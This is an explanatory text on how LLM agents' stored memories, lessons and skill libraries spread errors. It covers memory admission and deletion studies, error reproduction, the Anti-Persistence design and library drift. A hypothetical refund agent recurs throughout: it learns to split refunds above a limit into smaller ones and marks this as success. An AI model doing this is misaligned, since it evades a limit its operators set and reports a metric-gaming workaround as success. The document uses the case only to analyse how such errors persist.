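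Their criticism is stronger for skill libraries than for keyboards, because a single owner can replace a skill file for every agent overnight and nobody needs retraining. Some of David's conditions still apply, since other skills may call the old one and depend on its current behavior. But the owner will replace a skill only after learning that another is better, and agents that always use the first one produce no evidence about the second.

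Organisations have the same problem. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call it a competency trap. An organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, keeps practising it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make that one worth using. March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* notes that becoming more competent at existing procedures also makes experimenting with others less attractive. If agents have corrected one procedure until it succeeds 70% of the time, a fair trial would favour it over a new one that succeeds 60% of the time but would reach 80% after similar corrections.

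Skill libraries can build this preference into their rules. For example, Shi and colleagues' reliability score penalizes programs with few trials, which puts every new program at a disadvantage. Favoring new skills also does harm. When Mi and colleagues removed the oldest skills, regardless of their record, to make room for new ones, the Mastermind score dropped from 0.606 to 0.439.

### One draw for a thousand agents

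A small example shows how copying changes the result. Two procedures can complete a task, one 60% of the time and the other 80%. An agent that doesn't know these rates picks a procedure at random on each attempt until one succeeds, then always reuses it.

Consider an agent that picks at random between two procedures, with success rates of 60% and 80%, and keeps the first one that succeeds. On each attempt, the chance that it picks the worse procedure and succeeds is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the chance that it picks the better one and succeeds is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the attempt fails, it picks again. The agent therefore keeps the worse procedure with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40), or about 43%. This probability is high because the agent stops looking after one success, which is weak evidence about which procedure is better.

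If a thousand agents learn independently, about 430 keep the worse procedure and 570 the better one, and together they succeed on about 71% of later tasks. If one agent learns and the owner gives its library to the other 999, there is a 43% chance that all thousand succeed on 60% of later tasks and a 57% chance that they all succeed on 80%. The average is still about 71%, but the success rate of all thousand agents depends on which procedure the first one kept.

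The independent agents also let the owner compare the two procedures. After each agent has done a few more tasks, the owner can see that one group succeeds far more often and copy its procedure to everyone. A thousand copies of one library provide no such comparison, so the owner has to arrange a test. Fifty trials of each procedure would show the better one ahead about 98% of the time. If the owner skips the test and each of the thousand agents does a hundred more tasks with the worse procedure, they fail about 20,000 more tasks than they would with the better one.

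Faults in a shared skill are correlated in the same way. If the refund skill is used a thousand times with p = 0.05 and errors occur independently, about 50 uses go wrong and the skill gains close to $325 before the cost of making it. If there is instead a 5% chance that the skill contains a fault that spoils every use, the average gain is still $325, but the skill either gains $450 or loses $2,050.

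Correlated errors also make agreement between agents less informative. If three agents each err independently 5% of the time, all three are wrong together about once in 8,000 cases. Agents that run on the same language model are never fully independent, so they would all be wrong together more often than that. If all three follow the same faulty skill, they can agree on the wrong answer every time.

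## How wrong records spread: a study of three agents

A mistake can also spread inside a single agent's memory, because an agent that stores its own attempts later uses them as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple form of this, in which each record holds only a past task and what the agent did in response, not lessons or skills. For each new task, the harness adds the records of the most similar past tasks to the context. The researchers varied which records the system stored and which it deleted.

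### Medical questions, driving and network attacks

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code. In the original design, described in *EHRAgent* (2024), the agent reads similar past questions with their code, writes its own program, runs it, and revises it until it considers the question answered or runs out of steps. Xiong and colleagues gave it 2,392 questions about MIMIC-III, a hospital database. The agent read four past examples per question, and its memory started with 100 records.

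AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds from the car's state, the surrounding traffic and the goal. It planned 2,000 cases from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, using one past example for each. Its initial memory held 180 records from a separate part of the collection. A plan counts as a success if its average distance from the recorded path is below 2.5.

The third agent, CIC-IoT Agent, reads measurements of network traffic, such as how fast packets arrive, and picks the type of attack from a list that also includes harmless traffic. It had 1,200 cases, three examples for each, and 100 initial records that GPT-4o had written from separate training data. In most of the experiments, all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

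### How closely an agent follows a record

For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured how much the new task resembled the one in the retrieved record (input similarity) and how much the agent's new response resembled the stored response (output similarity).

The measures differ between agents. For medical questions, input similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the two questions, and a program that detects plagiarised code compares the answers. For network traffic, the researchers take the relative difference between two values of each measurement and average over all of them, so packet rates of 80 and 100 differ by 20/100 = 0.2. For driving, they turn the distance d between two paths into a score:

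output similarity = exp(−d²)

Identical paths score 1, paths at a distance of 0.5 score 0.78, and paths at a distance of 2 score 0.02. (The paper's appendix says the second path is the correct one, but that would measure accuracy, so the authors presumably meant the retrieved one.)

The two similarities rose together for all three agents. As the memory grew, the harness found closer matches, and the agents' responses came to resemble those records more. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. They also saw it in the driving agent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

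This correlation doesn't prove that the agents copied. Similar questions tend to have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would show some of the same pattern. The plots also use running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and any two averages that climb over time will look related. The experiments with altered records give better evidence.

### Four rules for what to store

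The experiments compared four rules for adding records to the agent's memory. Under the first, the agent keeps its initial records, which contain correct responses, and adds nothing. Under the second, it stores every attempt. Under the third, it stores whatever a language model approves. For medical questions, this approval is the agent's own signal that it has finished. For driving, a model checks whether the path heads roughly towards the goal, stays in the permitted area and avoids collisions, then answers yes or no. Under the fourth, the agent stores only responses that match the correct answer or, for driving, come close enough to it. The researchers used the datasets' answers in this way to simulate a careful human reviewer.

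The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed correctly, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Admission rule | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Store what a model approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
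| Store what matches the correct answer | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

In driving, the last two rules produced memories of almost the same size, but their results differ by 14 points, so the quality of the records mattered far more than their number. In intrusion detection, storing everything led to only three fewer correct cases out of 1,200 than adding nothing, a difference that could easily be chance.

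The medical agent's score nearly doubled under the third rule, even though its check was very poor. It answered about 750 questions correctly but approved 1,781 of its own answers, so at least 1,000 of the records it stored were wrong. The check did reject attempts that never finished, and a finished program with a wrong answer may still show which tables to read.

### How one wrong record becomes several

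Suppose a clinician asks how many patients received aspirin last year. The agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients, so it counts a patient with three prescriptions three times and returns 57 patients when the correct number is 41. The code runs without an error, and an agent that stores everything saves it.

The next question is about heparin. Its embedding is close to that of the aspirin question, so the harness retrieves the aspirin record. The agent changes the drug's name, keeps the same counting, and stores another wrong answer. When a question about insulin follows, the harness retrieves two records with the same mistake, and they seem to confirm each other. After four such questions, records with the mistake can fill all four places for examples, so the correct records from the initial memory no longer reach the context. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

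An agent can do worse with a large memory than with a small, fixed one. The records in the fixed memory are often poor matches for a new task, but they are correct. An agent that stores everything finds much closer matches and follows them more closely, but most of those records are wrong. At 13% accuracy, about 2,000 of the 2,311 records the medical agent added must have contained wrong answers.

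A small calculation with invented numbers shows where this leads. An agent retrieves one record at random for each task. It succeeds 60% of the time if the record is correct and 10% of the time if it is wrong. When the agent stores everything, the share of correct records in its memory approaches its own success rate, p, so in the long run

p = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.2. The agent starts at 60% with a correct memory and sinks to 20%. If a judge accepts every correct response and half of the wrong ones, the share of correct records becomes p / (p + 0.5(1 − p)), and the success rate settles at about 37%. Even a judge that misses half the mistakes therefore helps a lot, but the agent would still do better with its original memory. The driving agent's scores fall in this order.

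### Replacing the stored responses

To measure the effect of errors in memory, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored path with the correct one. From the start, each agent did worse with its own records than with the corrected ones. The gap widened over time when the agent stored every record or only those a model approved, which is consistent with errors building up.

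When the agent stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap closed. By the end of the run, after roughly 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones. Ida (2026), in slides about the study titled *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, suggests that a human driver's path is only a reference and may not be the best one available. The researchers later added an artificial task with exact answers, in which the agent never did better with its own records than with the correct ones.

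Once the errors in the paths were corrected, the memory that stored everything did only about as well as the one that stored what a model approved, despite holding almost twice as many records.

The researchers also added random noise to the paths in the driving agent's initial memory and gave it 500 tasks. Its success rate dropped quickly even when it stored nothing new, so the drop must have come from following the bad examples already in memory. When the agent does store its results, each bad example can lead to more bad records.

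### Correct records that make poor examples

Checking the answer can't catch every bad record. If each aspirin patient had exactly one prescription, counting prescriptions would give the right number of patients, and the faulty code would pass even the strictest of the four rules and be stored. The code would then give a wrong count the first time it was used for a drug that patients had received more than once.

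*Hippo* (2026), which describes another agent memory, traces a real case on the code-hosting site GitLab. A task asked which repositories with more than 100 stars the user had contributed to, and the correct answer was "N/A". The model that wrote a lesson from this task could see the answer, and advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and returned "N/A", although repositories with enough stars existed. It failed all eight attempts at each task. The researchers then hid the answer from the model writing the lesson and excluded lucky successes. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and with it the agent succeeded at all three tasks every time. Because they made both changes together, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

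Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for records that closely match a new task but don't help with it. In their data, such records show high input similarity and low output similarity, meaning that the agent retrieves them but then acts differently from the record. The conference version, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), describes them as executions that seem correct but have limited or even misleading value as examples. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most systems generally pass retrieved experience to the agent without testing whether its assumptions still hold for the current task.

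### Deleting records by use and by usefulness

The results of later tasks can reveal a poor example. Each time the agent uses a record, the outcome of that task is evidence about the record, and it costs nothing extra if the system already evaluates the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues built a deletion rule on this idea. Let Φ_i be the score of the i-th task that used a record, and n the number of such tasks. The system deletes the record after about five uses if

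(Φ_1 + … + Φ_n) / n ≤ β

For medical questions checked against the correct answers, Φ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the threshold β is 0.7. If the agent used a record for six questions and answered four correctly, the record averages 0.67 and the system deletes it. For driving, the system deletes a record if the paths planned with it had an average error above 5, twice the limit for storing a record.

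Another rule deletes records that the agent rarely retrieves. The medical agent deletes a record that it hasn't retrieved during a period of 200 tasks, and the other two delete one that they have retrieved at most once in 300. The researchers also combined the rules, and their 2025 formula deletes a record only if it meets both conditions. But the combination left smaller memories than either rule alone, which is only possible if one condition is enough. Ida's slides on the conference version also require only one condition.

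The next table shows the success rates, again with the number of records in brackets. The same judge decides what to store and how useful each record has been.

| Judge and deletion rule | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Correct answers, rarely used | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
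| Correct answers, not useful | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Correct answers, both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |
| Model, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Model, rarely used | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Model, not useful | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Model, both rules | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |

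Deleting rarely used records shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and never lowered any score by more than 1.5 points. Deleting unhelpful records raised all three scores when the system had the correct answers. When a model judged the answers instead, deleting unhelpful records lowered the intrusion score by more than seven points, because a judge that marks wrong answers as correct also counts failures that didn't happen against good records.

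Even if the judge scores every result correctly, blame is still imprecise, because the medical agent reads four records at a time and all four get the same score. A sound record that resembles many difficult questions will also look unhelpful. Deleting the aspirin record would not remove the heparin and insulin records copied from it. In systems that write lessons, errors can return through new lessons, as Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

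### Changing tasks and a full memory

To imitate work that changes over time, Xiong and colleagues sorted the medical and driving tasks into three groups by similarity and presented the groups one after another. Success rates varied between groups, but overall the agents did nearly as well as with the tasks in mixed order. In driving, storing paths close to the correct one did better than the mixed-order comparison, even without deletion. For medical questions, the combined rule did better than deleting by usefulness alone, perhaps because records from an earlier group soon go unused. But the correct answer to each question never changed, so the experiment can't show what happens when a stored procedure becomes outdated.

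The researchers also limited the medical agent's memory to 100 records, its initial size. After each task, the system first removed rarely used records and then, if the memory was still too full, the least useful one. The agent did much better this way than with a fixed set of 100 records. For the driving agent, larger limits brought the results gradually closer to those of an unlimited memory, as long as the judge was reliable.

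### Newer models, other starting memories and better judges

GPT-4o-mini is far weaker than the models that run agents today. The researchers saw the same trends when they repeated some driving experiments with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but those runs compared adding nothing with storing verified paths and didn't test storing everything. More recent work suggests that newer models still follow their records too closely. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, on services that changed without notice, for example by switching priority 1 from highest to lowest. When the documentation didn't explain such numbers, agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience and 23% with experience from before the change. All the experienced agents first used the old meaning. This is clearer evidence of copying than the correlation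 in Xiong and colleagues' study, because the right response now differed from the stored one. The six models don't include the strongest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Coding agents make the same kind of mistake. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 76 tasks that agents had solved in all three runs without memory. Across five memory systems, it found 115 failures in which a stored record had visibly shaped the wrong decision. The agent had usually treated the record as the solution without checking it against the current task.

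The choice of initial records may matter as much as the rules for adding to them. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, also used GPT-4o-mini, in a driving simulator. With their first set of stored experiences, two retrieval systems raised the share of motorway merges without a collision from 51% to 66% and 67%. Across ten sets, including the first, each system beat having no memory with only one set, and the share fell by about 20 points on average. Xiong and colleagues started all four admission rules from the same records, which makes the comparison between rules fair, but the size of the gaps could change with different initial records.

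A larger obstacle in practice is that the best rule needs correct answers, and an agent with access to those would seldom need to do the task. The conference version therefore tests better judges. Ida gives its results as success rates in per cent:

| Admission rule | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.75 | 40.11 | 71.50 |
| Store everything | 13.05 | 32.32 | 59.90 |
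| GPT-4o-mini approves | 26.19 | 36.92 | 74.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini approves | 32.21 | 40.01 | 68.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini approves, after further training | 34.66 | 47.37 | 79.50 |
| Matches the correct answer | 38.50 | 51.00 | 85.40 |

The intrusion detection figures changed most from the 2025 version, and they now clearly show that storing everything does harm there too. The trained judge provided much of the advantage of knowing the answers. It learned from 300 labelled examples, which Ida doubts are easy to collect for tasks without an obvious right answer.

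The artificial task shows how accurate a judge must be for storing new records to help. The agent predicts the output of a hidden formula, so the researchers could set exactly how large an error the check allowed. The success rate was 63.18% with a limit of 1.6, 65.78% with 1.4, 67.35% with 1.2 and 70.95% with 1.0. It was 67.53% when the agent added no records, so storing new ones raised the success rate only under the strictest limit.

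A system without correct answers to check against can also make more use of a model's judgments. *MemGuard* (2026) keeps a model's assessment attached to each record and continues to use it when deciding how to handle that record. It also keeps failed attempts in memory, as warnings instead of examples to follow. This did better on every tested combination of benchmark and model than using the assessments only once, to decide what to store.

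## Why deleting a bad rule may not remove the error

The agents that Xiong and colleagues studied stored only their own attempts. Many agents also store rules inferred from their attempts, which gives errors another way to persist. A faulty rule affects what the agent does in an episode, and the harness keeps the trajectory. Later, a language model reads that trajectory and infers a new rule with the same error. Wang and colleagues, in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction, as distinct from error propagation, in which later episodes retrieve and copy the stored error itself.

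### How a deleted rule comes back

On Wednesday, the refund agent inferred from one episode that it should split refunds above the limit. On Thursday, it retrieved this rule while refunding a $180 jacket, filed two refunds of $90 and got two confirmation numbers. It handled three more requests the same way. Its memory now holds five trajectories with split refunds, all marked as successes.

On Friday a manager finds the rule and deletes it. The next time the system writes lessons, the model reads the recent successes, in which large refunds went through in two parts, and writes "File large refunds in instalments." A search for the old rule's wording would not find the new rule. There is also more evidence for the mistake than when the agent first made it, because the old rule caused four of the five split refunds.

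In symbols, deleting a set of rules R changes the store of rules S but leaves the store of trajectories M as it was:

S⁺ = S \ R, M⁺ = M

If the system had already inferred a second rule from Thursday's trajectories, that rule would also stay in S unless the manager included it in R.

Wang and colleagues split the chance of a return into three factors. Let q be the chance that the lesson writer reads at least one trajectory made with a faulty rule in the context. Let α be the chance that the new rule is then faulty too, and η the chance that the system then stores it. One round of writing puts a faulty rule back by this route with probability

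q · α · η

With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the chance of a return in each round is 10%. Over 20 independent rounds, the chance of at least one return would be 88%. But an owner can lower each factor. Leaving out trajectories made under a faulty rule sets q to zero, and a good admission check lowers η. Wang and colleagues claim only that deleting the rule leaves the trajectories unchanged, not that maintenance must fail.

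To clean up everything derived from an entry, the system needs to track what was derived from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts instead of procedures. Its harness stored a message containing a made-up secret code, copied the code into a summary, and then deleted the message. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still gave the code in about two-thirds of cases, but never when the code had not been in its memory. Once the harness also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the message, the model no longer gave the code.

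That harness had a complete list of the summaries, which real systems often lack. The memory described in *MemTX* (2026) follows recorded derivations when it retracts an entry, but it can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. Ding and colleagues point out that summaries that drop detail can destroy the links such a repair would follow.

The harness could record which rules were in the context during each episode, as Wang and colleagues did for their analysis. The manager could then set aside Thursday's four trajectories along with the rule. This might discard too much, since a rule may have been in the context without affecting anything, and a trajectory with one mistake may contain useful steps. Deleting a single rule can also discard too much. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a rule that an agent cited on 75 of 80 test items. One clause was a sensible precaution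 and another came from a distracting sentence inserted into the tasks, so deleting the rule would have removed both.

### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores no rules. For each task, the harness retrieves trajectories from similar past tasks, and a language model may write guidance based on them. The agent uses the guidance once, and then the harness discards it. Only the new trajectory and its outcome go into memory.

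The system chooses among four modes:

| Mode | Trajectories it retrieves | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Up to five, successful or not | The records themselves |
| Imitation | Up to five successes | Patterns of action and when to use them |
| Strategic | Up to five successes | A plan with subgoals and ways to recover from problems |
| Corrective | Up to five failures, and one success if available | Mistakes to avoid, with reasons |

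To choose a mode, the system keeps a log of which one it used for each past task and how the task ended. Each attempt earns a reward

r = y − λκ

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, κ is the number of extra model calls spent on writing guidance (0 or 1), and λ is 0.05. A success therefore counts as 1 with the records alone and 0.95 with written guidance.

For a new task, the system looks up the ten most similar tasks in the log and averages the rewards for each mode. It gives more weight to tasks that are more similar or more recent:

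weight = similarity · 0.998^age

Age is counted in log entries, so an attempt loses half its weight after about 350 newer ones. The system then picks the mode with the highest score:

score = average reward + 0.5 · √(ln N / n)

N is the number of tasks the system looked up, and n is the number of those that used the mode. The second term favours modes that the system has seldom tried on similar tasks, which helps prevent lock-in. The system also rotates through the modes in the first three rounds and later picks one at random 10% of the time.

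In a constructed example from Wang and colleagues, the task is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table, and λ is 0.20.

| Mode | Similar past tasks | Average success | After cost | Bonus for few trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Imitation | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Strategic | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Corrective | 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.19 |

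The corrective mode is selected, so the model reads three failed attempts. In one, the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up. In another, it put a potato on the table before heating it. In the third, it searched the cupboards for a microwave that the task description had already listed. The model writes a rule against each mistake, and the agent finishes the task in six steps.

The harness then discards the three rules but keeps the trajectory they shaped, so bad guidance can still have lasting effects. Under this design, the refund agent's split refunds would count as successes, so the imitation mode could retrieve them and write the same bad advice for the next large refund.

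### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the design on ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of elementary science experiments). They used three open models, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. It then attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks (134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld) with the memory frozen. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks completed after the last round, averaged over three random seeds.

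| Model and benchmark | Trajectories | Stored lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
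| Gemma, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence scored highest of the four in every setting except Gemma on ScienceWorld, where storing both trajectories and lessons did better. Reflexion, which is not one of the four, beat it with Gemma on ALFWorld, 98.0% to 97.3%, but averaged only 52.9% overall. Adding stored lessons to trajectories lowered the score in seven of the nine settings.

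Writing guidance for each task didn't increase the average number of model calls. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for trajectories alone and 10.2 for stored lessons. But with Qwen, it used more calls than trajectories alone on all three benchmarks. A low count can also mean that the agent gave up early. With both kinds of memory, Llama made about one call per ScienceWorld task and completed 7.2% of the tasks.

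A more direct test changed only whether the system discarded its guidance or stored it for later tasks. Discarding was better in all four settings. Llama completed 54.7% of ALFWorld tasks with discarding and 26.7% with storing, which was below the 29.3% it completed with no memory. On WebShop, Llama scored 46.3% with discarding and 34.0% with storing, while Qwen scored 54.0% and 47.3%. The gap was smallest for Qwen on ALFWorld, at 96.0% against 92.7%.

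The lead over trajectories alone is less secure. Wang and colleagues tried eight other settings with Qwen, varying the recency weight, the number of trajectories retrieved and the number of logged tasks consulted. On ALFWorld, all eight beat trajectories alone, scoring between 86.0% and 92.0%. On WebShop, the eight settings scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for trajectories alone. The default settings did best in every comparison. If the researchers chose the defaults after seeing held-out scores, the main results are somewhat too favourable.

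### Is error reproduction the cause?

These experiments measure a difference in performance, and error reproduction is one possible explanation. Stored guidance could also lower performance because later episodes retrieve a bad rule directly, or because old advice distracts the agent from something more relevant. The comparison between storing and discarding guidance includes all these effects.

Some of the gain probably comes from fitting the advice to the task. *Skills on the Fly* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had already tested skills written for a single task from stored trajectories. When GPT-5.5 wrote the skills, agents completed 93.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 85.8% for the best skill written in advance. Error reproduction can't explain that difference, because the stored trajectories came from training tasks and the temporary skills added nothing to them.

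Anti-Persistence also looked for error reproduction in its logs. It flagged a stored lesson as harmful if held-out episodes that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than the others. In most of the six settings, lessons inferred from trajectories made with a flagged lesson in the context were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points for Llama on ALFWorld.

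This pattern could arise even if no error was passed on. If heating tasks are harder than the rest, a sound lesson about heating will look harmful, and so will later lessons inferred from those tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They don't report how many lessons were in each group.

They also tested the immediate effect of wrong rules on 30 AppWorld tasks. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills with the same purpose, one correct and one wrong. Qwen completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The test shows that correct skills helped, but it is only weak evidence that wrong ones did harm, because the drop from 23% to 20% is about one task. They did not test the whole chain, because no new rules were inferred from the resulting trajectories.

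*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that errors pass from old lessons to new ones, though in fewer steps. The researchers used puzzles in which the model has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another, and varied what GPT-5.4 could see and change when it updated its memory.

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
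|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons without rewriting any | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the trajectories and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the earlier lessons from the writer raised accuracy by 20 points, so they were making new lessons worse. The error passed through the writer's context here, whereas in error reproduction it passes through the agent's actions. Deletion helped in this experiment, even if it didn't undo all the damage.

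In another test, GPT-5.4 was given 19 puzzles that it could already solve without memory. It repeatedly updated its lessons using the correct solutions, and after ten rounds it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved all 19. The solutions were correct throughout, so the repeated updating must have caused the decline.

More capable models also declined. When a coding agent managed its own memory, GPT-5.5's score rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%.

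On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory, at most 85% with the lesson-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, and 90% with all the trajectories in its context. But on AppWorld, a version of ACE did best with two of the four models, so trajectories aren't always the better choice. Trajectories also accumulate until they no longer fit in the context, so a long-running agent eventually has to select or compress them.

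### When a lesson is worth keeping

Discarding every lesson also discards the good ones. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM (2026) had agents write lessons from AppWorld training tasks, then merged the duplicates. With all 191 resulting guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of test tasks, up from 79.8%. The guidelines stayed fixed during the test, so the trajectories they shaped did not produce further lessons. Freezing a store after it is built avoids this feedback loop while keeping the benefit of reuse.

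Stored lessons can also make a repair last. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), when an agent corrected a mistake and kept a lesson about it, 76.9% of the repairs still worked the second time the agent faced the task and 67.3% the third time. When the agent retried without lessons, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%.

Keeping a lesson therefore makes sense if some test can tell good lessons from bad ones. A model's approval is a weak test. *Anti-Persistence* reports a WebShop experiment in which GPT-5.5 reviewed each new skill before it was stored. This raised the score of the lesson store from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved skills to the Anti-Persistence method lowered that method's score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Requiring several reviewers to agree doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a system that stores a lesson only if two reviewers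 approve it, and warns that both may be wrong because they judge the existing evidence without trying the lesson out.

Checking records against what is already stored can increase errors. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write facts to a store and later read them back. A consistency check raised the share of false records to 99.3% with every model, because it favoured the majority of records, which were false.

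Even a lesson that many episodes support can be wrong. One of the IBM guidelines told the agent to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Many episodes had led to this rule, but that shows only that the agent kept drawing the same conclusion. Jayaram and colleagues had to correct the guideline by hand.

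A better test is to run the same task with and without the lesson. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialCraft*, did this with agents that use tools to answer questions about the layout of a scene. The agent attempts each training task four times, and the harness shows it a given lesson in a random two of those attempts. Let δ be the success rate with the lesson minus the success rate without it. After n tasks, the lesson's score is

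U = (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / (2 + n)

The 2 keeps the score close to zero until there is enough evidence. If three tasks give differences of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the score is 1/(3 + 2) = 0.2, which is just high enough for the system to merge the lesson into the skill it belongs to. The system deletes a lesson if its score is zero or less after three comparisons. Each comparison stays within one task, so a lesson doesn't look harmful just because the agent uses it on harder tasks. That could happen in the analysis of flagged lessons.

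On one benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.9% of questions correctly with this method. Accuracy was 66.2% when the system scored lessons by their plain success rate, 63.4% when a language model decided which lessons to remove, and 61.3% with no lessons. Most of the benefit of keeping lessons therefore depended on how the system chose them.

A skill can still look helpful in three comparisons by luck, and stronger evidence requires more tests. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) uses SkillsBench results to estimate how many tests a skill needs. For a typical helpful skill, the estimate is 56 task variants, each attempted with and without the skill, or 135 if the owner also wants to limit false approvals across a whole library.

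They also found that a useless skill submitted 20 times passes an ordinary check 42.4% of the time. Making the check stricter with each resubmission reduced this to 2.4%. In error reproduction, the lesson writer can resubmit a bad rule automatically, because it keeps inferring the rule from the same trajectories in slightly different words. An admission check should therefore treat a reworded rule as a resubmission of the old one, which requires a record of rejected and deleted rules.

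Even a careful comparison can show only that a lesson improves the outcome it measures. If success means getting a confirmation number, the rule to split refunds would pass, because the agent gets that number more often with the rule. To reject the rule, the comparison would also have to check whether a manager approved the refund.

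## What happens as a library grows and its contents go out of date

A library can get worse even if every skill in it was sound when the agent stored it. New skills compete with old ones for the few places in the context, and a procedure that once worked for ordering from a shop may fail months later because the shop has changed its rules.

*Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how growth alone could do this damage. The agent keeps adding skills without checking whether they help. Near-duplicates and outdated skills fill the search results, so the harness gives the model an unsuitable one. The agent fails more often, but no error message appears, so its owner may think the tasks have become harder.

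### How near-duplicates crowd out the right skill

Suppose the refund agent can read three skills per task. A customer returns a coffee machine bought with a gift card, and the money has to go back onto the card. In January the library has a general refund skill and a gift-card skill. By June the agent has also saved a skill after each of several ordinary refunds. With invented similarity scores, the ranking changes as follows:

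| Skill | Added | Similarity to the request | Rank in January | Rank in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund a coffee machine | March | 0.95 | – | 1 |
| Refund a lamp | February | 0.91 | – | 2 |
| File a refund | January | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |
| Refund an expensive item | April | 0.89 | – | 4 |
| Refund a kitchen appliance | May | 0.88 | – | 5 |
| Refund a gift-card purchase | January | 0.86 | 2 | 6 |

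The gift-card skill drops from second to sixth, although its text and score haven't changed. The agent now reads three versions of the ordinary procedure and sends the money to the wrong place. Merging the five ordinary skills into one would move the gift-card skill back to second.

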